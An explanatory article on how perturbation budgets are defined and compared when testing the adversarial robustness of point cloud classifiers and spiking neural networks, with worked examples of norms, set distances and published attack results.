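# Choosing perturbation budgets when testing the adversarial robustness of point cloud models and spiking neural networks

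## What is a perturbation budget, and why do points and spikes need their own?

An adversarial robustness test measures how a model performs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. The tester has to limit these alterations, and that limit is called the perturbation budget. Without one, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and a model that answered "dog" would be correct. Researchers who test image classifiers mostly reuse a few standard budgets. Those who test models of 3D shapes or spiking neural networks (networks whose units exchange brief all-or-nothing pulses) have more to decide, because the inputs to these models differ from pictures in ways that make the standard budgets hard to apply and sometimes meaningless.

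*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning system produce an erroneous output. It describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has full access to the model, to black-box, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Capabilities are the changes the attacker may make, and the perturbation budget limits those changes.

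An attack's success rate depends on more than the budget. In *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran an older attack, 3D-Adv, on 3D shapes with one fixed limit on how far points could move. With full access to the classifier PointNet, the attack succeeded every time. The same altered shapes fooled a second classifier, PointNet++, about 1% of the time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, states as a general rule that success rates have meaning only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models.

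In symbols, an untargeted attack on a model f looks for the change δ to an input x that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon ,$$

where y is the correct label and L, the loss, is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The constraint on the right is the budget, and it has two parts. The measure, written ‖·‖ₚ, turns a whole pattern of changes into a single number. The size, written ε and also known as the radius, caps that number. A radius of 0.5 means nothing until the measure is known.

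Three measures, the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, cover most of the literature. ℓ0 counts how many entries changed at all. ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares. ℓ∞ is the largest single change. Take an input of three numbers and two ways of altering it:

| Change to the three numbers | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 3 | 5.2 | 3 |

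A budget of ℓ∞ ≤ 3 permits the second change and forbids the first, while a budget of ℓ0 ≤ 2 does the opposite. The choice of measure therefore determines what kind of attack is tested. ℓ0 suits a few drastic edits, and ℓ∞ suits slight changes to the whole input. Carlini and colleagues add that the usual justification for any such limit assumes that small changes under the chosen measure don't change the input's true class. They also note that a suitable measure and radius may vary a good deal from task to task.

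### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Researchers mainly report test results as robust accuracy or attack success rate, which usually have different denominators. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when attacked within the budget. Attack success rate usually covers only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, and is the share of those that the attack causes it to misclassify.

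Results from *Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) show the difference between attack success rate and robust accuracy. The paper tests attacks that shift spikes in time, using 288 hand-gesture recordings from the DVS-Gesture test set. One spiking network correctly classified 274 of the unaltered recordings (95.14%). When the attack could move up to 1,000 spikes per recording, it succeeded on 76 of those 274 (27.7%). The network still classified 198 of the 288 recordings correctly, a robust accuracy of 68.75%. Subtracting the success rate from 100% would give 72.3%, because that rate excludes the 14 recordings the network misclassified before the attack.

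The general relation is

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

where clean accuracy is accuracy without any attack. The error from naive subtraction grows as clean accuracy falls. On another of their datasets, CIFAR10-DVS, the same type of network had a clean accuracy of 78.3% and the attack a success rate of 26%. The product is about 58%, against 74% by subtraction. (Yu and colleagues attacked only 100 correctly classified inputs there, so the 58% is an estimate.)

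*AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, instead computes the success rate over the whole test set and counts an input that the model already gets wrong as a success needing no change. Robust accuracy is then one minus the success rate. By that definition, the gesture attack above succeeds on 90 of 288 recordings, or 31.3%. Tang and colleagues state that they divide by the correctly classified samples. *Topo-ADV* (2026), another point cloud attack, gives the success rate as the percentage of adversarial examples that fool the classifier, which leaves it unclear whether inputs the model already got wrong are counted.

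Robust accuracy also has a stricter meaning. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of image models, defines it as the fraction of inputs on which the model is right for every change the budget permits. Computing that exactly is generally intractable. An attack may miss some failures, so the accuracy measured with it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

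### Fixed-budget and minimum-perturbation attacks

The attacks described so far work within a budget that the tester sets beforehand. A minimum-perturbation attack instead searches for the smallest change to each input that produces an error. Researchers summarise the sizes of these changes as a mean or a median. As Cinà and colleagues point out, the median is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. Counting the sizes below any radius also gives the success rate at that radius, whereas a success rate measured at one radius doesn't give the rate at others.

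*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Lun et al., 2025) shows how much the budget can affect an attack's success rate. It reports attacks on 100 correctly classified gesture recordings, made by switching individual input cells on or off. The best version of the paper's own attack succeeded on 52% of the recordings with fewer than 800 changed cells, and on all of them without a cap. The uncapped attack changed a median of 769.5 cells and a mean of about 1,732. The median is consistent with the 52% success rate, and the much larger mean suggests that a minority of recordings took far more changes.

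The same experiments included two older attacks, SCG and SpikeFool, and which one was stronger depended on the budget. Under the limit of 800, SCG succeeded at most 2% of the time and SpikeFool at most 16%. Without the limit, SCG reached 100%, changing a median of roughly 7,600 cells, and SpikeFool reached 69%.

### Point clouds, event grids and spiking neurons

A point cloud is a set of points in space that trace the surface of an object or a scene. Laser scanners produce point clouds directly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) represents a cloud as n points with three coordinates each, which a computer stores as a table of n rows. Shuffling the rows does not change the shape. Experimenters usually reduce every object to a fixed number of points, often 1,024, and commonly centre it and shrink it to fit inside a sphere of radius one.

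A conventional camera records whole frames at regular intervals, whereas each pixel of an event camera sends a signal only when the brightness at that spot changes. Each event has a time, two pixel coordinates and a polarity, which shows whether the pixel got brighter or darker. To feed events to a network, researchers divide the recording into time bins and keep a separate channel for each polarity. An integer grid stores the number of events in each cell, while a binary grid stores 1 if there were any events and 0 if there were none. According to Lun and colleagues, the binary format is used because most neuromorphic processors (chips built for spiking networks) accept only binary input. Their gesture recordings have 10 time bins, 2 polarities and 128 × 128 pixels, or 327,680 cells, so the limit of 800 changed cells is about 0.24% of the grid.

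The standard unit of a spiking network is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It holds a running total, the membrane potential u, which leaks away a little at each time step and rises or falls with the weighted spikes that arrive. When u reaches a threshold the neuron emits a spike of its own and u returns to zero:

$$u[t]=\tau\,u[t-1]\,(1-s[t-1])+I[t],\qquad s[t]=1\ \text{if}\ u[t]\ge V_{\text{th}},\ \text{otherwise}\ 0 .$$

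Here τ is the fraction of the potential that remains after one step, I the incoming signal, V_th the threshold and s the output spike. Suppose τ is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and each incoming spike adds 0.7. Two spikes in consecutive steps bring the potential to 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05, and the neuron fires. Delay the second spike by one step and the potential reaches only 0.175 + 0.7 = 0.875, so it stays silent. The number of incoming spikes is the same in both cases. (The all-or-nothing output also has no useful derivative, so attacks that follow gradients need a smooth stand-in, the surrogate gradient.)

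Researchers also test spiking networks on ordinary images. They either present the same image at every time step (direct coding) or draw random binary spikes whose probability follows each pixel's brightness (Poisson coding). Image budgets apply unchanged in these tests. Lun and colleagues used ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Their strongest attack on a directly coded network succeeded 69.6% of the time at the smaller radius and 100% at the larger.

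### Why 8/255 does not carry over

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8, about 3% of the full range. RobustBench uses this budget for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, alongside an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 for ImageNet's larger images. Croce and colleagues took these budgets from earlier work, which chose them so that no permitted change should alter the true label.

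*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the conventional budget of 8/255, with the leaderboard's standard attack, alters images so much that simple detectors catch nearly every case. The budget is still in use, and Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, take it as their example of a fixed training budget. Against a one-step attack that always uses its whole budget, their example model did badly at 2/255 and well at 6/255. Training at only one size had adapted the model to certain sizes of change and left it weak against others within its training budget.

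Even for images, the meaning of a budget of 8/255 depends on the scale of the pixel values. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, a 2026 study of financial charts, defines its budgets on raw pixel values between 0 and 1 and converts them whenever a model receives standardised inputs. If standardising divides each value by 0.25, for example, a budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.13.

Unlike pixel values, point coordinates have no natural range, so the distance represented by the image budget of 8/255 depends on how the shape is scaled. If a car 4 metres long is scaled to just fit in a sphere of radius one, 8/255 is a movement of about 6 centimetres. For a cup 10 centimetres across, scaled the same way, it is about 1.6 millimetres. In a scanner's raw coordinates, it depends on the unit the scanner uses. Tang and colleagues set their ℓ∞ radii at 0.18 and 0.45, roughly 6 and 14 times 8/255. When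 they built altered shapes against PointNet and tried them on PointNet++, their own attack succeeded 30% of the time at the smaller radius and 54% at the larger. These ratios don't measure how much more severe the radii are than the image budget, because units of distance and brightness aren't comparable.

A point cloud can also gain or lose points, while an image of fixed resolution always has the same number of pixels. The ℓ norms compare two inputs entry by entry, so they require the same number of points before and after the perturbation, as Naderi and Bajić note. When the numbers differ, researchers use the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances, which are based on nearest neighbours. *3D-ANC* (2025), a paper on defending point cloud classifiers, notes that Chamfer distance often substitutes for ℓ2.

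Binary event grids have a more basic problem. Each cell is 0 or 1, so the smallest possible change to a cell is 1. An ℓ∞ radius below 1 therefore forbids every change, and a radius of 1 lets the attacker rewrite the entire recording. Flipping k cells always gives an ℓ2 distance of √k, so an ℓ2 budget only limits the number of flips. That leaves counting the flips directly with ℓ0, which Carlini and colleagues had already suggested for tasks with binary features.

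But a count of flips doesn't measure how far a spike moves in time. Moving a lone spike to an empty bin empties one cell and fills another, so it counts as two flips whether the spike moves one bin or nine. In the example above, a one-step delay stopped the neuron from firing. Yu and colleagues therefore limit the largest shift of any spike, the sum of all shifts, or the number of spikes that move.

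## How is a budget set when the attacker moves points?

When an attacker only moves points, the tester can limit how far they move from their original positions. Alternatively, the tester can treat the original and perturbed clouds as sets and limit the distance between them, ignoring which point went where. Papers use both methods, and different papers sometimes use the same name for different formulas.

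### Limits on how far points travel

Take a cloud of N points and write δᵢ for the displacement of point i, a list of three coordinate changes. Researchers limit one of three quantities:

- the largest change to any single coordinate, $\max_i \|\delta_i\|_\infty$
- the largest distance any point moves, $\max_i \|\delta_i\|_2$
- the ℓ2 norm of the whole cloud's changes, $\|\Delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2^2}$

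A coordinate limit of ε lets each point move up to ε in either direction along each axis, so it stays within a cube of side 2ε. A distance limit of ε keeps it within a ball of radius ε. The cube has nearly twice the ball's volume, and its corners lie about 1.73ε from the point's original position. Either limit can be called "ℓ∞". For example, Naderi and Bajić describe the ℓ∞ norm in words as the maximum difference between the points, which suggests the ball, but their formula gives the cube.

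The whole-cloud ℓ2 norm works differently, because all the points draw on one shared allowance. The three quantities are related by

$$\max_i\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\max_i\|\delta_i\|_2\le\|\Delta\|_2\le\sqrt{N}\,\max_i\|\delta_i\|_2\le\sqrt{3N}\,\max_i\|\delta_i\|_\infty .$$

A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates. If the attacker changes every coordinate by the maximum of 0.05, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.77. If the 0.05 limit instead applies to the distance each point moves, the largest possible ℓ2 norm is 1.6. An ℓ2 limit of 2.77 doesn't keep each coordinate's change within 0.05, because the attacker could move a single point by 2.77, which is more than the diameter of a unit sphere.

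### Distances between two point sets

For each point x′ of the altered cloud X′, find the closest point x of the original cloud X. Chamfer distance averages the results and Hausdorff distance takes the largest:

$$D_C=\frac1N\sum_{x'\in X'}\min_{x\in X}\|x'-x\|_2,\qquad D_H=\max_{x'\in X'}\min_{x\in X}\|x'-x\|_2 .$$

Earth mover's distance instead pairs every original point with a different altered point and adds up the distances, using whichever pairing φ gives the smallest total:

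$$D_{EMD}=\min_{\varphi:X\to X'}\sum_{x\in X}\|x-\varphi(x)\|_2 .$$

The Chamfer formula above is the one in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019). Other papers square each distance, sum the distances instead of averaging them, or also include the distance from each original point to the nearest altered one. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, average the squared distances in one direction and call the result the Chamfer "measurement", because it doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, as a true distance must. Naderi and Bajić sum the squared distances in both directions and mention averaging as an option.

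Xiang and colleagues searched in only one direction because they used these set distances for attacks that add points and leave the originals in place, where a search from the original points always returns zero. *AdvPC* (Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues, 2019) gives the same one-way formulas for attacks that move points, where the result of the omitted search may not be zero. The direction can matter a lot for Hausdorff distance too. Naderi and Bajić describe their formula as searching from the altered points, but as written it searches from the original ones.

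### The same ℓ2 radius at two sampling densities

Suppose the ℓ2 budget is 1 and the cloud has 1,024 points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. The attacker can move one point by 1, or every point by 1/32, since 1,024 × (1/32)² = 1. The table compares the two changes when the points move straight out from the surface, then repeats the comparison with 2,048 points. It uses Liu and colleagues' form of Chamfer distance.

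| Change with an ℓ2 norm of 1 | Largest coordinate change | Largest distance moved | Chamfer | Hausdorff | Earth mover's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1,024 points moves by 1 | 0.58 to 1 | 1 | 0.00098 | 1 | 1 |
| All 1,024 points move by 1/32 | 0.018 to 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 32 |
| 1 of 2,048 points moves by 1 | 0.58 to 1 | 1 | 0.00049 | 1 | 1 |
| All 2,048 points move by 0.022 | 0.013 to 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 45 |

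The coordinate change is a range because it depends on the direction of the move. A move along one axis changes a single coordinate by the full distance, while a diagonal move changes all three coordinates by a smaller amount. For moves in other directions, the three set distances in the table are upper bounds, because a moved point may land closer to another original point than to its own starting position.

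If the number of points doubles and the ℓ2 radius stays the same, an attacker can still move a single point just as far, but can shift the whole cloud by only 0.022 instead of 0.031. Keeping the shift at 0.031 would require raising the radius from 1 to √2. Testers therefore need to report the number of points along with an ℓ2 radius. Coordinate and distance limits apply to each point separately, so the number of points doesn't affect them.

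Chamfer distance depends even more on the formula. For the same two changes at 1,024 points:

| Version of Chamfer distance | One point moves by 1 | All points move by 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, averaged, not squared (Liu and colleagues) | 0.00098 | 0.031 |
| One direction, averaged, squared (Xiang and colleagues) | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| One direction, summed, not squared | 1 | 32 |
| One direction, summed, squared | 1 | 1 |
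| Both directions, summed, squared (Naderi and Bajić) | 1.01 | 2 |

Without squaring, the broad shift measures 32 times as large as the single large move. With squaring, the two are equal, because the one-way sum of squares is then the squared ℓ2 norm. Searching in both directions doubles this sum for the broad shift but adds only about 1% for the single move, because the point's original position is only about 0.11 from its nearest neighbours.

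These differences can go unnoticed in published results. Hamdi and colleagues give the averaged, squared formula. Under that formula, a hard ℓ2 limit of 1.8 at 1,024 points caps the Chamfer distance at 1.8²/1,024, or about 0.003. But they report a Chamfer distance of 0.26 for PointNet under that limit, so the reported figures must be on another scale, perhaps a sum over the points, for which the cap would be 3.24.

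### Why sliding along the surface costs little

Liu and colleagues prefer Chamfer distance to the ℓ norms for judging how visible a perturbation is, because the ℓ norms don't give lower values to movements along an object's surface. Such movements are hard to see, since the points still trace the same shape.

On the sphere in the example, neighbouring points are about 0.11 apart, so every spot on the surface is within roughly 0.08 of an original point. Sliding a point half a unit along the surface therefore adds at most about 0.08 to the sum used to compute the Chamfer distance, while moving it half a unit straight outwards adds 0.5, even though both movements count equally in the ℓ2 norm.

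One-way Chamfer and Hausdorff distances, measured from the altered points to the original ones, can miss the loss of a shape. If every point moved onto a single original point, the shape would vanish, but both distances would be zero because each altered point would still coincide with an original one. Measuring from the original points as well would detect the change, as would earth mover's distance, which can't match many original points to one altered point.

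Liu and colleagues' Chamfer attack guards against this by adding a small ℓ2 term. It searches for the displacements that maximise

$$J-\lambda\big(D_C+0.002\,\|\Delta\|_2\big),$$

where J is the classifier's loss and λ is a weight. For the collapsed sphere the ℓ2 term comes to about 0.09, against 0.002 for either change in the earlier table.

They also tested a limit that doesn't count sliding along the surface, because it measures Hausdorff distance to the object's surface instead of to its points. Their program rebuilds the surface as a mesh of triangles and moves any point further than 0.05 from the mesh back within that distance. The result depends less on how densely the surface was sampled. With point-to-point distance, a limit of 0.05 would prevent a point from landing in the middle of a gap on the example sphere, even if it stayed on the surface. The attack also limited its gradient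 steps to a combined ℓ2 length of 1. It succeeded on 89.8% of shapes against PointNet and 98.8% against PointNet++, but only 34.5% against DGCNN, a classifier that links each point to its neighbours.

### Hard limits and penalties

Any of these measures can serve as a hard limit or as a penalty. With a hard limit, the attack takes a step that raises the classifier's loss, then brings any result that exceeds the budget back within it. For a coordinate limit of 0.18, it clips every coordinate change to between −0.18 and 0.18. For an ℓ2 limit, it shrinks all the displacements by the same factor. If their norm is 4 and the limit is 1.8, it multiplies each one by 0.45.

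A penalty attack has no such step. It minimises

$$f(x')+\lambda\,D(x,x'),$$

where f falls as the attack gets closer to success, D is a distance and λ is the price of each unit of distance. A high price discourages large changes without ruling them out. If the classifier is hard to fool, the search may simply pay more.

Hamdi and colleagues ran both kinds against the same classifiers. The table gives the average size of the resulting changes for the versions without the extra component that their own attack adds.

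| Constraint | PointNet: largest coordinate change, ℓ2, success | DGCNN: largest coordinate change, ℓ2, success |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 penalty, λ = 1 | 0.11, 0.31, 100% | 0.28, 1.53, 99.2% |
| Chamfer penalty, λ = 1 | 0.12, 0.31, 100% | 0.20, 1.55, 67.9% |
| Hard coordinate limit (0.1 for PointNet, 0.18 for DGCNN) | 0.04, 0.55, 100% | 0.12, 2.12, 86.7% |
| Hard ℓ2 limit (1.8 for PointNet, 2.8 for DGCNN) | 0.09, 0.38, 100% | 0.23, 1.45, 99.8% |

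With the same weight λ, the ℓ2 penalty produced changes about five times as large on DGCNN as on PointNet, so reporting λ does not specify a budget. Weights are not comparable between distance measures either. With earth mover's distance as the penalty, also at λ = 1, success fell to 68.4% on PointNet and 2.1% on DGCNN. Part of this drop is probably due to scale, since earth mover's distance sums over all the points and can be 32 times the ℓ2 norm at this density.

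No attack exceeded the hard limits, and most stayed well below them. After an attack succeeded, Hamdi and colleagues tried again with a smaller limit, so the average change on PointNet was only 0.04, when 0.1 was allowed. Compared with the ℓ2 limit, the coordinate limit led to smaller individual changes but a larger ℓ2 norm, because the attack spread its changes over more of the cloud.

Some attacks combine a hard limit with a penalty. Liu and colleagues' Chamfer attack passes each coordinate change through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. This is formally a hard limit, but in a cloud scaled to a sphere of radius one it lets a point move most of the way across the object, so in practice the penalty has to keep the changes small.

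### From the 2018 attack to ℓ∞ radii of 0.18 and 0.45

Xiang and colleagues' point-shifting attack, which later papers call 3D-Adv, used an ℓ2 penalty in its loss to keep the change small, rather than a fixed radius. For each shape, it tried ten values of the penalty's weight, λ, and kept the smallest change that worked. The researchers sampled 1,024 points from each of 250 objects in ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed shapes, and scaled them to fit a ball of radius one. For each object, they tried to make PointNet predict each of nine wrong classes.

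All 2,250 attempts succeeded, so the useful measure is the size of the changes. Their mean ℓ2 norm was 0.30 overall, 0.09 for the easiest pair of classes and 0.47 for the hardest. About 80% of the points moved less than 0.005, and most of the others moved no more than 0.03. If the changes were spread evenly over 1,024 points, a norm of 0.30 would move each point by less than 0.01.

Liu and colleagues also ran a plain gradient attack with fixed ℓ2 radii. Against PointNet it succeeded on 96.9% of correctly classified shapes at a radius of 1, 99.1% at 2 and 99.4% at 3. The radius made more difference when a filter first removed outlying points, with success rates of 46.6%, 56.9% and 62.1% at the same radii. The few failures without the filter probably reflect a weaker search rather than a tight budget, since Xiang and colleagues had needed far less than 1 for targeted attacks, which are harder.

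Hamdi and colleagues compared attacks at a fixed radius, which they call a "norm-budget". They added hard limits to 3D-Adv and another penalty attack so that all the attacks worked under the same constraint, then plotted success against the radius, using ten ℓ∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.75 and ten ℓ2 radii from 0.1 to 7. Their ℓ∞ limit applies to each coordinate separately, as the formula and the clipping step show, so a point can move a Euclidean distance of up to 0.31 at a radius of 0.18 and up to 0.78 at a radius of 0.45.

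The paper's main results use those two radii. Hamdi and colleagues chose 0.18 because the attack on DGCNN reached its maximum success there, and they say they picked 0.45 arbitrarily, about midway through the remaining range. Neither choice is based on what people can see or on when a shape stops looking like its class. DGCNN was also the hardest of their four classifiers to attack, so a radius chosen for it is larger than necessary for attacking the others. When Xiang and colleagues attacked PointNet, most of the points that moved appreciably moved no more than 0.03, a sixth of the smaller radius.

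AdvPC is an attack that also tries to fool the classifier after another network has cleaned up the altered shape. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.18, it succeeded on 94.8% to 99.2% of shapes, depending on the classifier, and with a budget of 0.45, on 97.2% to 99.2%. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.8, it succeeded on 85.2% to 98.0%, and with a budget of 4.0, on 98.4% to 98.8%. Raising the budget made a large difference only against DGCNN, where the success rate rose from 85.2% to 98.8% under ℓ2.

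When Hamdi and colleagues tested the altered shapes on a classifier other than the one attacked, the larger radius raised the success rate in one case and lowered it in the other. Shapes built against DGCNN fooled PointNet 19.6% of the time at a radius of 0.18 and 32.8% at 0.45, while the rate for shapes built against PointNet and tested on DGCNN fell from 22.4% to 20.4%. The best possible attack can't get worse with a larger budget, because that budget includes every change the smaller one allows. However, the search targeted the first classifier and wasn't required to find changes that also fool the second. The success rates also include ordinary mistakes, because Hamdi and colleagues count every misclassified shape as a success, and DGCNN misclassified 6.3% of unaltered shapes.

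The same two radii appear in the 2025 medial-axis attack of Tang and colleagues, but it is less clear what they limit there. The attack represents a shape by 128 spheres that fit inside it, alters the spheres, and generates a new cloud with eight points per sphere. The new points have no counterparts in the original cloud, so an ℓ∞ limit needs a rule for pairing points between the two clouds. Tang and colleagues don't give such a rule, say whether the limit applies per coordinate or per point, or describe any clipping. Their objective includes a Chamfer penalty, with a weight of 10 for the 0.18 budget and 1 for the 0.45 budget, and a penalty on changes to the spheres, whose weight also drops tenfold.

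The reported distances don't establish whether the limit applies to each point or to each coordinate. At the 0.18 budget, the average Hausdorff distance for attacks on PointNet was 0.055. If that is a plain distance, it is possible under either limit. If it is squared, as in Xiang and colleagues' formula, the plain distance is about 0.23, which is too large for a per-point limit of 0.18 but possible under a per-coordinate one.

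The table shows the attack's success at the two radii, counting only shapes that the classifier classified correctly before the attack. ScanObjectNN contains scans of real objects, and the other two datasets are synthetic.

| Dataset | Built against and tried on PointNet: 0.18, 0.45 | Built against and tried on DGCNN: 0.18, 0.45 | Built against DGCNN, tried on PointNet: 0.18, 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
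| ShapeNet Part | 81.0%, 99.8% | 99.3%, 100% | 21.1%, 44.2% |
| ModelNet10 | 81.6%, 88.8% | 97.1%, 100% | 24.1%, 75.2% |
| ScanObjectNN | 99.8%, 99.7% | 100%, 100% | 22.7%, 23.4% |

On ModelNet10, the larger budget tripled the success rate of adversarial shapes transferred from DGCNN to PointNet, but it made almost no difference on the real scans. The increases on the synthetic datasets can't be attributed to the larger radius alone, because the penalties were also ten times weaker.

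## How is a budget set when the attacker adds or removes points?

The ℓ norms require the same number of points before and after an attack, so they can't measure an attack that adds 100 points to a cloud of 1,024. Padding the original table with rows of zeros doesn't solve the problem, because each new point would then be measured by its distance from the centre of the object. A point added on the surface would count as a change, but one added at the centre would not.

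Researchers start by counting the points added and removed. Let a be the number of points in the altered cloud that weren't in the original, and r the number of original points missing from the altered cloud. Adding 100 points gives a = 100 and r = 0. Removing 200 gives a = 0 and r = 200. Replacing 100 points gives a = 100 and r = 100, and leaves the size of the cloud unchanged.

In *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) use a simpler count, the difference in the number of points between the original and adversarial clouds. They use it for attacks that only add or only remove points, where it works. For attacks that replace points, the difference is always zero, even if the attacker replaces the whole cloud.

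A count also needs the size of the cloud beside it. Removing 200 points takes away 19.5% of a 1,024-point cloud but 9.8% of a 2,048-point cloud. (Shares in this section are of the original cloud. As a share of the enlarged cloud, 100 points added to 1,024 are 8.9% instead of 9.8%.)

### Independent added points

Limiting the number of added points doesn't limit where they go. A point on the object's surface and a point ten radii away both count as one, although they can affect a classifier very differently. PointNet computes features for each point, then keeps only the largest value of each feature across the cloud, a step called max pooling. An exact copy of an existing point therefore has no effect, but a distant point can change the prediction if it has the largest value for enough features.

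The critical points are those that supply at least one of these largest values. Xiang and colleagues started their point-adding attack by placing new points at the positions of critical points. They then moved the new points to fool PointNet, while a penalty based on either Hausdorff or Chamfer distance kept them near the object. They didn't fix the number of points in advance, because a count has no useful gradient for the search to follow. Instead, they took the critical points of the finished cloud and counted those that had moved more than 0.01.

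| Penalty | Average number of points added | Success rate | Largest distance from the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamfer | 51 | 100% | 0.42 |
| Hausdorff | 88 | 100% | 0.18 |

Under the Hausdorff penalty, once one point is 0.18 away, the others can move just as far without raising the penalty. The squared Chamfer penalty rises about as much for one point at 0.42 as for five at 0.18, so the attack can place a few points far away if most stay close. Xiang and colleagues consider the Hausdorff result less noticeable because it has fewer outliers, and suggest combining the two penalties.

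The 0.18 is the largest distance that one attack produced, not a limit that anyone set. It is a plain distance, whereas the Hausdorff losses in the same paper are squared, so the average loss of 0.0105 corresponds to a distance of about 0.10. This 0.18 is unrelated to the coordinate limit of 0.18 that Hamdi and colleagues later chose for moved points.

### Limits on both count and distance

A budget can let the attacker add up to k points, each within a distance h of the original cloud. Limiting the average distance instead of each point's distance is looser. With 100 new points and an average limit of 0.1, the attacker can place 99 on existing points and the last one 10 units away.

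Zhang and colleagues set a budget that combined the number of added points with an average distance, the one-way Chamfer distance without squaring. Their attack places the new points at random and then moves them to lower PointNet's score for the correct class. PointNet's accuracy was 89.2% without an attack.

| Points added, at most | Chamfer limit | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8% |
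| 16 | 0.2 | 85.1% |
| 32 | 0.3 | 84.3% |
| 32 | 0.4 | 83.9% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 80.3% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 75.1% |

Rows with the same number of points show the effect of distance alone. With 100 points, PointNet lost another 5 percentage points when the limit rose from 0.5 to 2.0. The step from 32 to 100 points also raised the distance limit, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of points.

The effect of a distance limit depends on which points are averaged. If an attacker adds 32 points, each 0.3 from the object, the average distance is 0.3 over the new points but about 0.009 over the whole cloud, because the 1,024 original points each contribute zero. Zhang and colleagues treat the two averages as equal, but only the sums are equal. If their limit of 0.3 applied to the whole cloud, the new points could sit an average of 9.9 units away, so they probably averaged over the new points. Even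 then, a limit of 2.0 hardly restricts the new points, because it equals the diameter of a unit sphere.

The two attacks also show that the number of points is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Xiang and colleagues made PointNet predict chosen wrong classes every time with about 51 effective points, while this attack left most predictions correct, even though it used up to 100 points and any wrong answer counted as a success.

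### Added clusters and small objects

Xiang and colleagues also tested attacks that add one to three compact groups of points. Here the hard limit is the number of groups. One version adds ball-like clusters of 32 points, with penalties on each cluster's width and its distance from the object. The other adds miniature aeroplanes of 64 points each, with a penalty on changes to the aeroplane's shape in place of the width penalty. (They chose aeroplanes to imitate small drones hovering around the target.)

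| Groups added | Clusters: total points, average width, success | Aeroplanes: total points, success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32, 0.54, 78.8% | 64, 54.6% |
| 2 | 64, 0.31, 98.2% | 128, 93.8% |
| 3 | 96, 0.18, 99.3% | 192, 97.3% |

Limiting the attacker to one cluster does not by itself make the budget tight. The average single cluster was over half a unit wide, in a cloud that fits inside a ball of radius one. With three clusters, each could be a third as wide. A budget for clusters therefore needs to specify the number of clusters, the number of points in each, and a limit on their width and distance from the object.

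The success rates behind these averages also differ widely between classes. For the hardest pair of original and target classes, adding one cluster worked 4% of the time and adding three worked 80% of the time. Adding three aeroplanes worked 56% of the time on their hardest pair.

### Sticks and sinks

Liu and colleagues considered separate clusters unrealistic in a cloud meant to show a single object. Two of their attacks reshape the object instead, without changing the number of points.

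The first adds thin sticks that start at the surface. It moves the 100 points with the most influence on the classifier's loss, draws a line from each one back to the surface, and spreads other points from the object along these lines. The spacing along the sticks is half the average distance between neighbouring points, so the number of points it takes depends on the sticks' total length. Setting the number of sticks at 100 therefore doesn't determine how much of the cloud the attacker replaces. In the earlier example of 1,024 points on a sphere, the spacing would be about 0.055. A hundred sticks of length 0.1 would then use about 180 points, and sticks twice as long would use twice as many.

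The sink attack uses 30 movable centres that pull nearby points towards them. It moves point i from xᵢ to

$$x_i^*=x_i+\tanh\Big(\sum_{j}(s_j-x_i)\,e^{-(\|s_j^0-x_i\|_2/w)^2}\Big),$$

where $s_j^0$ is the starting position of sink j, $s_j$ its final position, and w the distance over which its pull fades. Liu and colleagues set w to seven times the average distance between neighbours, or about 0.77 on the example sphere. At that distance from its starting position a sink still has 37% of its full pull, so 30 sinks can move practically every point. The number 30 describes the attack's controls. The limits on the actual change are those for moved points, here an ℓ2 penalty and the same tanh limit as in the Chamfer attack.

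Without any filtering, sticks succeeded on 93.8% of correctly classified shapes against PointNet and 83.2% against DGCNN. Sinks succeeded on 99.9% and 100%.

### Removing the points that matter most

The natural budget for removal is the number of points removed, because the one-way Chamfer distance used for added points stays at zero no matter how many are removed. Xiang and colleagues ruled out removal so that the points would still cover the object's surface. Zhang and colleagues argue that removal is realistic because scanners often miss parts of an object.

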